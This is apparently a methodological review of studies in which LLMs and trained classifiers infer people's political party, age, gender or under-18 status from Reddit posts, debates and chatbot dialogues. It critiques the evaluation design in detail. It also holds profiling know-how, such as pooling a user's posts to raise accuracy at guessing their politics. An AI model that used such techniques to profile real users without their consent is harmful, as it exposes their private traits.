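On Debate.org, GPT-4o led the best trained classifier by 8.8 points on political texts and by 0.7 points on general ones. Lee and colleagues report that the 0.7-point difference was not significant. Llama did worse, and on Reddit texts as a whole, six of the ten trained classifiers outperformed Llama.

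GPT-4o returned a correctly formatted answer for 96.1% of the Debate.org texts. If its score of 0.647 leaves out the remaining 3.9%, counting them as errors would lower it to about 0.62, level with TF-IDF.

To find the source of GPT-4o's advantage, Lee and colleagues averaged its stated confidence over all the texts containing a given word. Confidence was low for "penny", "foods" and "space", and high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also for "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Many of the high-confidence words were about equally common in both parties' texts, such as "minimum wage" in debates on economics. A bag-of-words model can't use such a word to tell the parties apart, but GPT-4o can take into account the writer's opinion of the minimum wage, much as GPT-4 used context in the senators' tweets. This helps less in debates on nonpolitical topics such as video games. Across the 22 general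 categories on Debate.org, GPT-4o's F1 correlated with how closely the debates resembled political ones (0.57) and with how many of the users also debated politics (0.63).

### Pooling a user's texts

The researchers wanted to classify people, and most people in the data had written more than one text. Pooling means combining the guesses about a user's separate texts into one guess about the user. Let s be +1 if the model labels a text Republican and −1 if it labels it Democratic, and let c be its stated confidence. Lee and colleagues pooled in three ways:

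- Majority vote takes the sign of Σ s, so every text counts the same.
- Confidence weighting takes the sign of Σ c·s.
- Maximum confidence discards all texts except those on which the model was most confident for that user, and takes a majority vote among them.

Suppose GPT-4o labels a user's three texts about films Republican with confidence 2 each, and one about gun control Democratic with confidence 5. The majority vote is Republican, 3 to 1. Weighting the votes by confidence also makes the user Republican, by 6 to 5. The maximum confidence rule keeps only the gun control text, so it labels the user Democratic. On Reddit, this third rule kept an average of 2.4 texts per user out of 23.

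| Method | Single text | Majority vote | Confidence weighting | Maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org: GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| Debate.org: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.619 | 0.646 | 0.655 | 0.654 |
| Debate.org: TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.615 | 0.574 | not tried | not tried |
| Reddit: GPT-4o | 0.624 | 0.676 | 0.735 | 0.734 |
| Reddit: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 0.548 | 0.612 | 0.664 |
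| Reddit: Sentence-BERT, naive Bayes | 0.585 | 0.631 | not tried | not tried |

In theory, voting should help much more than this. If a model is right on 65% of texts and its errors are independent, a majority of five texts is right with probability

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76.

GPT-4o's majority vote on Debate.org raised its score by less than three points, from 0.647 to 0.674.

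One reason is that many errors come from the writer, so they are not independent. A Republican who wants drugs legalised and mostly debates drug law will look like a Democrat in text after text. Suppose the model gets 80% of texts right for the two thirds of users who are typical of their party, but only 35% for the rest. The average is still 65%, but a vote over five texts is right for only 71% of users. With fifty texts each, accuracy drops to about 67%, since the model gets nearly every typical user right and nearly every untypical one wrong.

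Many users also have few texts to pool, and pooling changes nothing for a user with only one. Luu, Tan and Smith found in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time* that most Debate.org users took part in at most one debate. The party-labelled debaters average 6.3 texts each, but a few very active people probably account for much of that average.

### Whether the folds kept writers apart

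Cross-validation may have held the pooled scores down as well. Lee and colleagues report training on 80% of the data in each fold and testing on the other 20%, but do not specify whether they split the data by user or by text. If they split it by text, a trained classifier was trained on texts by some of the test debaters and could learn to recognise them, as BERT may have done with the speakers at congressional hearings. An author-disjoint split prevents this by putting all of a writer's texts on one side.

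Their results suggest that they split the data by text rather than by user, so the same writers could appear in both the training and test sets. They were concerned that a few very active debaters might distort the training, so they repeated the Debate.org experiment with at most ten texts per user. They describe the results as similar overall, but on single texts logistic regression on TF-IDF fell from 0.615 to 0.572 while GPT-4o rose from 0.647 to 0.659. The smaller training set may explain part of the fall, but the classifier should not have lost so much if its training data had included none of the test writers. In the original experiment, the classifier also did worse on users (0.574) than on texts (0.615). This fits a split by text, because scoring by user removes the extra weight of the prolific writers it had already seen.

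The pooled LLM scores also suggest that the cross-validation folds were split by text rather than by user. In a separate analysis without folds, Lee and colleagues set aside half of the users and filtered out general texts that looked political, so they could pool all of a user's remaining texts. GPT-4o's single-text F1 on Reddit was 0.626, almost the same as in cross-validation. Its pooled scores were much higher, at 0.731 by majority vote and 0.850 by maximum confidence, compared with 0.676 and 0.734 in cross-validation. The two sets of pooled scores should have been close if the folds had kept each user's texts together. Splitting by text would leave a typical Reddit user with fewer than five texts to pool in each fold, instead of 23.

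If this reading is right, the cross-validation favoured the trained classifiers on single texts, and GPT-4o's true lead is larger than the headline figures. With at most ten texts per user, it led by five points on general Debate.org texts (0.628 to 0.577) instead of 0.7. The near-tie outside politics may therefore be largely due to writers whom the trained classifiers had already seen. The 0.850 is more worrying for privacy, because a 2024 model with no training on the task misjudged only roughly one in seven of these partisan users once it had their recent posting history.

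### Confidence scores for one side only

Pooling favoured the LLMs in another respect. Most of the trained classifiers can produce confidence scores, but Lee and colleagues pooled their predictions only by majority voting, on the grounds that such models do not generate these scores. Logistic regression computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), its estimate of the probability that the writer is a Republican, and Luu and colleagues used this kind of output as a debater's probability of winning. Naive Bayes and the tree-based methods also produce probabilities, and a support vector machine produces a distance from the boundary between the classes, which can serve the same purpose.

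The natural way to pool probabilities is to add the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For the user with three film texts and one about gun control, suppose logistic regression gives a 55% chance of Republican for each film text and 10% for the gun control text. The log-odds are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and −2.20, which sum to −1.6, so the pooled answer is Democratic. A majority vote would give Republican because it ignores the difference between 55% and 90% confidence. The researchers could also have joined all of a user's training texts into one document and trained on whole users, which suits TF-IDF because TF-IDF has no length limit.

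On Reddit, GPT-4o's best pooled score is 10.4 points above the best trained classifier's. The lead falls to 4.5 points when both use majority voting, so more than half of it depends on maximum-confidence pooling, which was used only for the LLMs. GPT-4o's stated confidence was evidently good enough to rank texts, whether or not it is accurate as a probability. Llama trails six of the ten trained classifiers on Reddit with majority voting and overtakes the best of them only with maximum confidence. The Debate.org result is more robust, because GPT-4o leads by ten points there with majority voting on both sides.

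### How far the claim goes

Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that LLMs infer political alignment reliably, "significantly outperforming traditional machine learning models". GPT-4o did beat ten traditional classifiers on two sites without labelled examples from either. This is more impressive because the classifiers were probably tested on some of the same writers they were trained on, which would have helped them. The claim is weaker for LLMs in general, since Llama lost to most of the trained classifiers on single Reddit texts. "Reliably" is also generous for a method that gets about a third of single texts wrong.

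The researchers caution that the scores may not carry over to the wider population, because each site has its own culture and both samples consist of people who chose to reveal or signal their politics. They also note that the study covers only English texts, American parties and two LLMs. Because the LLMs' makers do not disclose the pretraining data, the researchers cannot tell how far the predictions reflect biases in it.

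GPT-4o may also have seen the Debate.org data in training, because the corpus that Durmus and Cardie released, including party labels, has been public since 2019. But to use the labels, it would have had to match an anonymous text to a user and then to that user's profile, which seems unlikely for thousands of little-known debaters. The Reddit comments are a better test, because Lee and colleagues collected each user's latest comments in September 2024 or later, and many of these must be newer than the August snapshot of GPT-4o. The model scored higher on political texts from Reddit than on Debate.org texts, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of its success.

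### Frozen embeddings in place of a fine-tuned encoder

Half of the trained classifiers used frozen Sentence-BERT vectors, the study's closest equivalent to a BERT-family baseline. On Debate.org the best of them scored 0.568 on single texts, well below TF-IDF. This doesn't show that encoders are bad at the task, because freezing an encoder measures what it learned in pretraining. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) freezes encoders for that purpose.

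The vectors probably covered only part of each debater's text. Lee and colleagues do not name the model behind their baselines, but it is probably all-mpnet-base-v2, which they use elsewhere in the paper. According to its Hugging Face model card, that model is meant for sentences and short paragraphs and by default ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces, or roughly 290 English words. Debates on the site average 1,575 words in the filtered set used in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), or nearly 800 per debater. The vector would then describe little more than the first third of a typical text, and Luu and colleagues note that some debaters use the first round only to propose or accept the debate. TF-IDF, by contrast, counted the words of the whole text. On Reddit, where the texts are probably shorter, the frozen vectors did slightly better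 than TF-IDF. Reddit comments also make up about 60% of the data on which Hugging Face's community team trained the model.

A second handicap is that the vectors come from a model trained to recognise subject matter. The team trained it to pick out which of many sentences belongs with a given one, such as the reply to a comment or a rewording of a question, but two people on opposite sides of gun control write about the same subject. Lee and colleagues' results give some evidence for this. Their best classifier for separating political debates from the rest on Debate.org used Sentence-BERT vectors and reached 0.800, ahead of the best TF-IDF model at 0.782. But the same kind of vector was worse than word counts at telling which side a writer was on.

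Fine-tuning could fix the second problem by training the vector itself to separate the two parties, but it is hard to predict how much this would help. *Evidence > Intuition* (2022) compares the same encoders frozen and fine-tuned. In classifying news stories by topic, fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5% and that of a BERT pretrained on clinical notes from 87.5% to 92.6%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 93.3% to 91.7%. Frozen vectors already do well at recognising news topics, so fine-tuning may help more with party.

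The missing comparison with a fine-tuned encoder would not have been difficult to run. Researchers had already built transformer classifiers for the political leaning of texts, including one from 2023 cited in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025). Each Debate.org fold had nearly 18,000 training texts, more than Törnberg's 10,000 tweets, but they came from at most 3,511 writers, and an encoder can easily memorise individual writers instead of learning what members of a party have in common. A fair test would keep each writer in one fold, split long texts into pieces of up to 512 tokens and pool the encoder's probabilities for each user. A fine-tuned encoder would very likely beat the frozen vectors on Debate.org. Matching GPT-4o's 0.711 on political texts looks much harder, since the best trained classifier scored only 0.623 and may have benefited from seeing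 the same writers in training.

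## Predicting age and gender from Reddit posts

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) fine-tuned an encoder to predict the age and gender of a Reddit post's author, and prompted GPT-4o to do the same. GPT-4o identified gender correctly for 76% of posts and the encoder for 72%, a gap too small to show which is better. With five age bands to choose from, GPT-4o was right for 41% of posts and the encoder for 66%, although part of the encoder's lead probably came from learning about the dataset rather than about how people of different ages write.

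Yu and colleagues ran the comparison as a preliminary step in building a mock social network, where volunteers post, like and comment for a few minutes and then see what an AI system infers about them. They wanted to check that a classifier could make these inferences, and they write that they did not aim for a complete evaluation. Their account therefore omits several details that a reader needs to judge whether the comparison was fair.

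### The posts and their labels

The posts came from *RedDust*, a dataset that Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2020) built from Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. They searched for phrases in which users describe themselves, such as "I am a mother", "I am 30 years old" or the bracketed "I [35m]" that is common in relationship forums. They left out popular gaming and role-playing forums, where "I am a priest" may describe a character. Each user with a match got a label, which applied to all of that user's posts in the dataset. Annotators checked 50 labels of each kind and found no mistakes on age and two on gender. Finding no mistakes in 50 labels is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

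RedDust contains labels and post numbers but no text, so Yu and colleagues downloaded the posts from Reddit, where some no longer existed. They recovered 7,745 posts, of which 3,760 had an age label and 3,985 a gender label. They fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa, an encoder like BERT but pretrained for longer on more text, on 80% of the posts and kept the other 20% for testing. They gave GPT-4o a post and a list of labels and told it to answer with only one label, so it could not reason first in its answer.

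The labels were noisy. Yu and colleagues noticed users with a recorded age of 99 who were discussing Minecraft, and removed such cases by hand. Plausible but wrong ages, such as a 40-year-old labelled 22, are harder to spot, so some errors probably remain in both the training and the test posts.

### Seven hundred posts against one hundred

RoBERTa's accuracy comes from 700 posts and GPT-4o's from the first 100 entries of the dataset. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, measured on separate samples of n₁ and n₂ posts, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is

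(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

On gender, the two terms under the square root are 0.76 × 0.24 / 100 = 0.00182 for GPT-4o and 0.72 × 0.28 / 700 = 0.00029 for RoBERTa. The square root of their sum is 0.046, and the margin is about twice that, so the gap is 0.04 ± 0.09. GPT-4o could therefore be anywhere from about 5 points worse to 13 points better. On age, the same calculation gives 0.25 ± 0.10, so RoBERTa is well ahead even at the low end of about 0.15.

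Nearly all the uncertainty comes from GPT-4o classifying only 100 posts. If it had classified 700, the interval for gender would have shrunk to about −0.01 to +0.09. With about 920 posts for each model, the interval around a gap of 0.04 would just have excluded zero. Using the same posts for both models would also have helped, because a paired test could then compare them post by post.

The formula also assumes random samples, and the first 100 entries of a file are not a random sample. A histogram in the paper shows that the first 100 age-labelled posts cover only ages 15 to 30. If GPT-4o's test posts had the same range, they clustered around the age-band boundaries at 19 and 27, where mistakes are easiest to make.

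Another reason RoBERTa's score may be too high is that it may have been trained on other posts by the test users. RedDust users have between 10 and 100 posts each, and Yu and colleagues do not report an author-disjoint split. Such overlap also helped the trained classifiers on Debate.org.

The interval does not cover the uncertainty that comes from using a single training run. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of bipolar disorder, retrained the best model from the RedDust paper with the published settings. It got an AUROC of 0.80 on age, where Tigunova and colleagues had reported 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. The study attributes the drop to the random starting point of training. A difference of that size would not reverse a 25-point gap in accuracy, but it is larger than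 the gap on gender.

For predicting gender, having more text per writer seems to matter more than the choice between RoBERTa and GPT-4o. The best model Tigunova and colleagues trained, a neural network from 2019, reached 86% on gender when given all of a user's posts, and the retrained version reached 84.9%. Both scores are well above those of RoBERTa and GPT-4o on single posts, even though Tigunova and colleagues had first removed the posts in which users stated their gender.

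### What fine-tuning may have taught RoBERTa about age

RoBERTa was trained on about 3,000 age-labelled posts, enough to learn which age bands are common on this part of Reddit, while GPT-4o could only guess how common each band was. Yu and colleagues do not report the share of posts in each band, so readers can't tell how close always guessing the most common band would come to the 66%.

A logistic regression in the RedDust paper predicted gender with 57% accuracy, although its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. About 57% of the test users were therefore probably of one gender. If the same was true of the recovered posts, RoBERTa and GPT-4o both did comfortably better than always guessing the more common gender.

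Yu and colleagues do not report macro F1 either, which would have shown whether RoBERTa could recognise older users at all. A classifier that never predicts the two oldest of five age bands cannot have a macro F1 above 0.60.

Yu and colleagues also based the age bands on the data, plotting the ages and choosing cut-offs to fit the distribution: under 19, 19 to 26, 27 to 45, 46 to 65, and 66 or over. GPT-4o had the same bands in its prompt, but it had to estimate the writer's age and compare it with the cut-offs, whereas RoBERTa could learn directly which kinds of post fall on either side of 27. An estimate of 25 for a 28-year-old is close but falls in the wrong band, so it gets no credit.

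RoBERTa could also learn a bias in the labels. RedDust records each user's age at the time of their most recent comment, not at the time of each post. If someone mentions turning 24 and their most recent comment comes three years later, the post is labeled 27, and a model that correctly infers 24 picks the wrong band. If writers are spread evenly over the ages 19 to 26 and every label is three years too high, three of the eight year groups end up in the next band. An encoder trained on such labels learns to guess slightly older, but a prompted model has no way to learn this adjustment.

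A researcher can put some of this information into the prompt. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four LLMs could tell if a single sentence states or implies something about its speaker, such as being elderly. Removing the annotators' written guidelines from the prompt lowered F1 on "elderly" from 0.835 to 0.649 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.640 to 0.370 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guidelines barely changed the results on "child", where the best F1 was about 0.45 either way. Gao and colleagues trained no encoder for comparison, but their results suggest that a prompted model can score much lower when the prompt omits the labeling conventions. Yu and colleagues could have told GPT-4o how RedDust records ages and roughly how common each age band is.

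### Near misses and wild misses

Accuracy does not account for the order of age bands, so a guess of "27 to 45" for a 26-year-old counts as just as wrong as a guess of "66 or over". Yu and colleagues observed that GPT-4o's wrong answers were often closer to the true band than RoBERTa's, a difference that accuracy does not measure.

A simple measure for ordered classes numbers the bands 1 to 5 and averages the distance between the predicted and the true band:

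mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |predicted band − true band|.

Correct answers have zero error, so the mean absolute error is the share of posts misclassified times the average number of age bands by which those predictions were off. RoBERTa misclassified 34% of posts and GPT-4o 59%. If every GPT-4o miss was off by one band, its error would be 0.59, and RoBERTa's would be higher only if its misses were off by more than 0.59 / 0.34 = 1.74 bands on average. That would be a large average distance, since most writers are under 46 and so belong to the three lowest bands.

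A reversal is easier under mean squared error, because squaring the distances gives large misses more weight. Suppose that three quarters of RoBERTa's misses were off by one band and a quarter by two. Their average squared distance would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75, and RoBERTa's mean squared error would be 0.34 × 1.75 = 0.595, slightly worse than GPT-4o's best case of 0.59. With the same predictions, RoBERTa would still lead on mean absolute error (0.425 to 0.59) and be 25 points ahead on accuracy. Yu and colleagues don't report how far off the wrong answers were, so their observation could mean a reversal or only a smaller lead.

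A constant guess should also be scored on these measures. If the five age bands made up 20%, 40%, 35%, 4% and 1% of the data (invented figures), always answering "19 to 26" would give a mean absolute error of 0.66, only slightly worse than GPT-4o's best case.

Bands of unequal width also distort the distances. Placing a 27-year-old one band too low counts the same as placing a 45-year-old one band too low, even though the errors in years can differ. Asking each model for an age in years would avoid this and allow a comparison with the average error of 4.8 years that Nguyen and colleagues found for their crowd of Dutch players.

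### Why the weaker model won the job

Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4o despite its score on age because they planned to give volunteers a report on age, gender, region and personality, and no labelled dataset covers all four. GPT-4o could also explain its guesses, which a fine-tuned RoBERTa cannot do. Mistakes mattered less than usual because the researchers wanted to see how people react when a system misjudges them. These are good reasons, but they concern this project rather than the task of predicting age.

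GPT-4o then profiled 218 volunteers and, judged against their accounts with the recruitment company Prolific, was right about gender for 78% and about age for 43%. The two-point rise from the Reddit test is no evidence of improvement, because the margin of error on samples this small is at least ten points. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call it "a marked improvement" and credit the extra information from likes and follows. GPT-4o also saw each volunteer's display name and self-written profile, which can reveal a person's gender. The volunteers' feedback suggested that it tended to underestimate their ages. They were older than the typical writer in the Reddit data, and about 37% of all participants were aged 25 to 34.

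GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be much better at this task. Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a male of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. With no further context, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right and GPT-4o got 25%, compared with 33% for random matching. But when the models had to name an age without a list to choose from, Claude Fable 5 came within three years of the teenager's age in only 26% of attempts, and GPT-4o never did. These results suggest that Yu and colleagues' 41% is out of date as a measure of prompted models, and that supplying the age bands in the prompt helped GPT-4o, although three texts picked because they defy expectations are weak evidence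 about Reddit posts in general.

### Moving trained classifiers to another site

RoBERTa's 66% applies to posts from the same source as its training data. *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling* (Chen, Roth and Falenska, 2024) tested such classifiers on text from other sources. It used two English datasets, the social media data from the 2013 PAN competition and the Bar-Ilan University blog corpus, both with the age groups 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47. The researchers joined everything by one author into a single text, so that no author could appear on both sides of a split, and balanced the data by gender.

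On each dataset they trained four classifiers on TF-IDF word counts and fine-tuned three similar pretrained networks, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They trained every model six times with different random seeds and averaged the scores, then tested each model on the other dataset. The table gives accuracy for the best word-count model and for RoBERTa.

| Tested on | Trained on | Gender: logistic regression | Gender: RoBERTa | Age: logistic regression | Age: RoBERTa |
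|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN 2013 | PAN 2013 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| PAN 2013 | Blogs | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Blogs | Blogs | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Blogs | PAN 2013 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

RoBERTa's accuracy at predicting bloggers' age halved when it was trained on PAN instead of blogs. Both RoBERTa and BERT, which scored 0.38, did worse than always guessing a single age group, which would have scored 0.43. On gender, RoBERTa kept some of its accuracy when trained on PAN and tested on blogs, scoring 0.69 against a baseline of 0.50. When trained on blogs and tested on PAN, it did little better than guessing, though the blog training set had only 4,200 authors, compared with almost 76,000 for PAN.

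Chen and colleagues give the age baseline on the PAN texts as 0.36, the score for always guessing "20s", the largest group in the training data. The largest group in the test data is "30s", with 14,408 of 25,359 authors, so always guessing "30s" would be right 57% of the time. Logistic regression's 0.56 on its home dataset is slightly worse than that guess, and RoBERTa's lead over it is 8 points rather than 29.

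A change in the age mix explains some of the collapse. Teenagers make up 3.3% of the PAN training authors but 42.7% of the bloggers in the test set, and a classifier that has learned that teenagers are rare will hardly ever predict one. A researcher who knows both mixes can correct for this by multiplying each predicted probability by the group's share on the new site, dividing by its share in the training data, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. For example, if a classifier trained on PAN gives an author probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 for the three age groups, and the ratios of the new to the old shares are 12.9, 0.75 and 0.38, the corrected probabilities are 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06. The prediction changes from "20s" to "10s".

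This correction assumes that each group writes the same way on both sites, which the gender results contradict. Men and women were equally common in both datasets, so differences in gender balance cannot explain why RoBERTa lost about ten points on gender. Chen and colleagues also found that stylistic differences between men and women varied between datasets. Women used more adjectives than men in the English PAN data, but men used more in the Spanish PAN data.

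The researchers suspected that RoBERTa was using topic as a proxy for gender, so they automatically sorted the English PAN training texts into topics and examined the model's mistakes on texts it had not trained on. Men who wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture were more likely to be misclassified as women, and women who wrote about games were more likely to be misclassified as men. This pattern would also explain why gender prediction transfers poorly between sites, since the link between handbags and women varies by site. It does not prove that the model relies on topic, because the researchers did not remove the topic words and measure the effect. They also found errors in both directions on topics that men and women share, such as marketing and religion, so topic alone is a poor guide to gender.

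RoBERTa misclassified men more often than women. Calculated from the error counts in the appendix, recall on the English PAN training texts was 66% for women and 52% for men. For teenage boys it was 37%, so the model classified most of them as female. The overall accuracy of 59% on this balanced dataset does not show these differences.

Nobody appears to have tested a prompted LLM on the same two datasets, and Chen and colleagues leave LLMs to future work. A prompted model isn't fine-tuned on either site, so it could be run on both test sets and compared with the encoder trained on the other dataset. It would not be hard to beat the transferred encoder's 0.38 on the bloggers' age, but it might be hard to beat the 0.76 of the encoder trained on the blogs. The blog corpus has been public with its labels since the 2000s, though, so a good score there could be partly due to contamination. Until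 someone runs this test, the argument for prompting on an unfamiliar site is based on how poorly transferred encoders do.

### Stated age and inferred age

All of these classifiers had to infer age from indirect evidence. Many social media users state their age outright, and encoders transfer much better between sites when the task is to detect those statements. *Overview of the 9th Social Media Mining for Health Applications* (Xu, Lopez-Garcia et al., 2024) describes a 2024 workshop competition in which systems had to decide whether a post allows a reader to determine the writer's exact age. The teams had 8,800 labelled tweets and 100,000 unlabelled Reddit posts for training. The test set combined 2,200 tweets with 6,000 Reddit posts from forums on dry eyes and social anxiety, so systems had to classify posts from a site for which they had no labelled training data.

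Numbers that are not ages make the task harder. Sankar, Suraj and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *IITRoorkee@SMM4H 2024*, a post about a glasses prescription that begins with "64" and another about "20/20" vision. Their RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on the labelled tweets alone, had an F1 of 0.878 on the test set for posts that reveal an age.

In *SMM4H’24 Task6*, Singh, Bedi and Kaur (2024) both fine-tuned BERTweet, a BERT-family encoder pretrained on tweets, and prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open LLM, with instructions and a few examples.

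| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, fine-tuned | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.716 | 0.889 | 0.793 |

BERTweet and Mistral found the same share of the posts that reveal an age and differed only in false alarms. For every 1,000 such posts, each model found about 890, but Mistral also flagged about 350 posts that revealed no age, compared with about 80 for BERTweet. Mistral's F1 is less impressive than it looks. The class shares that Xu and colleagues report imply that about 53% of the test posts revealed an age, so flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.70.

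Singh and colleagues put far more work into the encoder than into prompting Mistral. They added training examples by translating tweets into German and back, trained BERTweet on a balanced set, used it to label the Reddit posts, and trained again with those labels included. They ran Mistral in a compressed form with random sampling. A larger model with a better prompt would surely have produced fewer false positives. The result is good evidence for the fine-tuned encoder, which scored 0.900 on a test set made up mostly of posts from another site, but only weak evidence against prompting.

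A prompted model may guess a person's age or gender when asked to extract only what the person stated. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) used an LLM to extract the stated age and gender of people who had posted in the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, but the LLM sometimes guessed, for example by turning "my husband" into "male". The paper therefore kept a label only where the LLM agreed with a fixed search pattern, which left 119,063 of 456,200 posts.

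Yu and colleagues' test may have mixed inferring age with extracting it from posts that state it. To measure inference, Tigunova and colleagues removed the posts used to label users before testing any classifier. Yu and colleagues do not mention doing this. If posts saying "I am 24" stayed in, GPT-4o should do well on them, unless the recorded age was a few years later than the stated one. Its score of 41% suggests that such posts were rare or that their stated ages did not match the recorded ones. Separating posts that state an age from those that don't would show which explanation is right. The same separation matters when a system estimates age from a conversation with a chatbot.

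## Detecting minors in chatbot conversations

On Reddit, a fine-tuned encoder beat GPT-4o at sorting writers into age bands. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, which tested whether a system could tell from a chatbot conversation that the user was under 18. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had an F1 of 0.856 on minors when prompted directly, compared with 0.654 for a fine-tuned Chinese encoder. The encoder was at a disadvantage because every dialogue in its training data stated the user's life stage and none of the test dialogues did. Half the users in the test set were minors, but on a real service, where minors are a small share of users, every method in the study would raise far more false alarms per minor detected than it did in the test.

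### The dialogues and the systems

The benchmark consists of 8,328 synthetic multi-turn dialogues in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues generated 4,338 from anonymised posts in PsyQA, a public collection of questions from people seeking psychological help, and 3,990 from the topics of 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations. In the second group, the source determines the label, so the user in a dialogue based on a school textbook is always a minor. The researchers deliberately made the adult dialogues hard to classify by including university students with teenage-sounding worries and adults studying for examinations.

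They used 5,830 dialogues for training, 833 for validation and 1,665 for testing. The training and validation dialogues state the user's life stage, while the test dialogues only hint at it, for example through a timetable or a parent's rules. The test dialogues also come from different PsyQA posts and different school subjects. The main systems were:

- **Fine-tuned encoder.** Chinese-RoBERTa-wwm-ext, a Chinese relative of RoBERTa, which the researchers trained in three passes over the data.
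- **Fine-tuned safeguard model.** Aegis, an LLM that NVIDIA adapted to flag unsafe content, which they trained in one pass to flag minors instead.
- **Direct prompting.** Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt that explained the age limit, how to weigh conflicting evidence, and that a cue counts only if it concerns the user.
- **Full system.** The same Gemini model inside a longer procedure of the researchers' own design.

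The full system first retrieves up to three similar training dialogues with their labels, which Gemini may use only to check its answer for consistency. Gemini then fills in a form with the evidence for a minor and for an adult, quoting the user's words and leaving out cues about other people, such as when a parent asks on behalf of a child. If the evidence is insufficient, the answer is "adult". Before the test, a second LLM, DeepSeek-V3, proposed 25 changes to the instructions over three runs, working from the mistakes on the validation dialogues. An automatic check accepted 11 of them. The full system is not zero-shot, since it uses the same labelled dialogues as the encoder.

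### Training on stated ages

An encoder learns little from training examples it already classifies with confidence. Suppose a training dialogue contains the line "I'm in eighth grade and my mum takes my phone at ten." Once the encoder has learned that "eighth grade" indicates a minor, it may assign this dialogue a 99% probability of coming from a minor, and the adjustment to its weights shrinks to a hundredth of its full size. The encoder then learns almost nothing from the phone rule, which is the kind of cue it will need for the test dialogues.

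A prompted LLM doesn't have this problem, because it learned about parents and bedtimes in pretraining. The first version of the full system, before DeepSeek-V3's changes, had an F1 of 0.90 to 0.92 on the validation dialogues and 0.90 on the test dialogues, so losing the explicit statements hardly affected it.

A real service could create the same shift. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and its classifiers flag conversations in which a user mentions being under 18. The company has also written that it was developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is a minor. If it trained the new classifier on conversations its existing classifiers had flagged, the training examples would come from teenagers who state their age, but the classifier would need to detect those who don't, as in the work by Zhang and colleagues.

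To avoid this problem, a provider could delete the statements of age from the training texts, as Tigunova and colleagues did with Reddit posts, or take the labels from identity checks. Zhang and colleagues did neither for the encoder, so their result shows how badly an encoder does when trained on the wrong data. The encoder would very likely have scored higher with even a few hundred implicit training dialogues. They also report only one group of training settings. The encoder could process at most 512 tokens, and Chinese encoders of this type usually treat each character as a token, so the limit is about 500 characters. In some of the dialogues, the cue to the user's age comes late.

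### Average precision and F1

Average precision (AP) measures how well a classifier ranks cases. To calculate it, sort the dialogues by the classifier's score, from most to least likely to involve a minor, and go down the list. At each true minor, note the share of minors among the dialogues so far. AP is the average of these shares:

AP = (1/M) Σ P(k), summed over every rank k that holds a minor,

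where M is the number of minors and P(k) is the precision among the top k dialogues. A random order gives an AP of about the share of minors in the data, which is 0.5 here.

Suppose that six dialogues have scores of 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and that the first, second and fourth involve minors. The precisions at those three ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so their mean, the average precision (AP), is 0.92. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would flag no dialogues and its F1 would be zero. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would leave the ranking unchanged, but the classifier would flag four dialogues, three of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.86.

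These are the results on the test dialogues, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Average precision | F1 on minors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.815 | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.636 |
| Aegis safeguard model, fine-tuned | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.896 | 0.528 |
| Gemini, prompted directly | 0.882 | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| Full system | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.904 |

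Flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of 0.667 on this test set, slightly better than either fine-tuned model. But F1 on a single class favors such a rule, which would classify only half of the dialogues correctly. The precision and recall figures imply that the encoder classified 66% correctly and Aegis 73%.

The encoder trails prompted Gemini by less than 7 points on AP but by 20 points on F1. One likely cause of the larger F1 gap is the 0.5 cut-off. A fine-tuned model's probabilities are adjusted to its training data, so 0.5 may no longer separate the classes well after a shift. This is clearest for Aegis, which flagged only about 490 of the 1,665 dialogues. It was right about 90% of those but missed nearly half of the minors, and a lower cut-off would have caught many of them.

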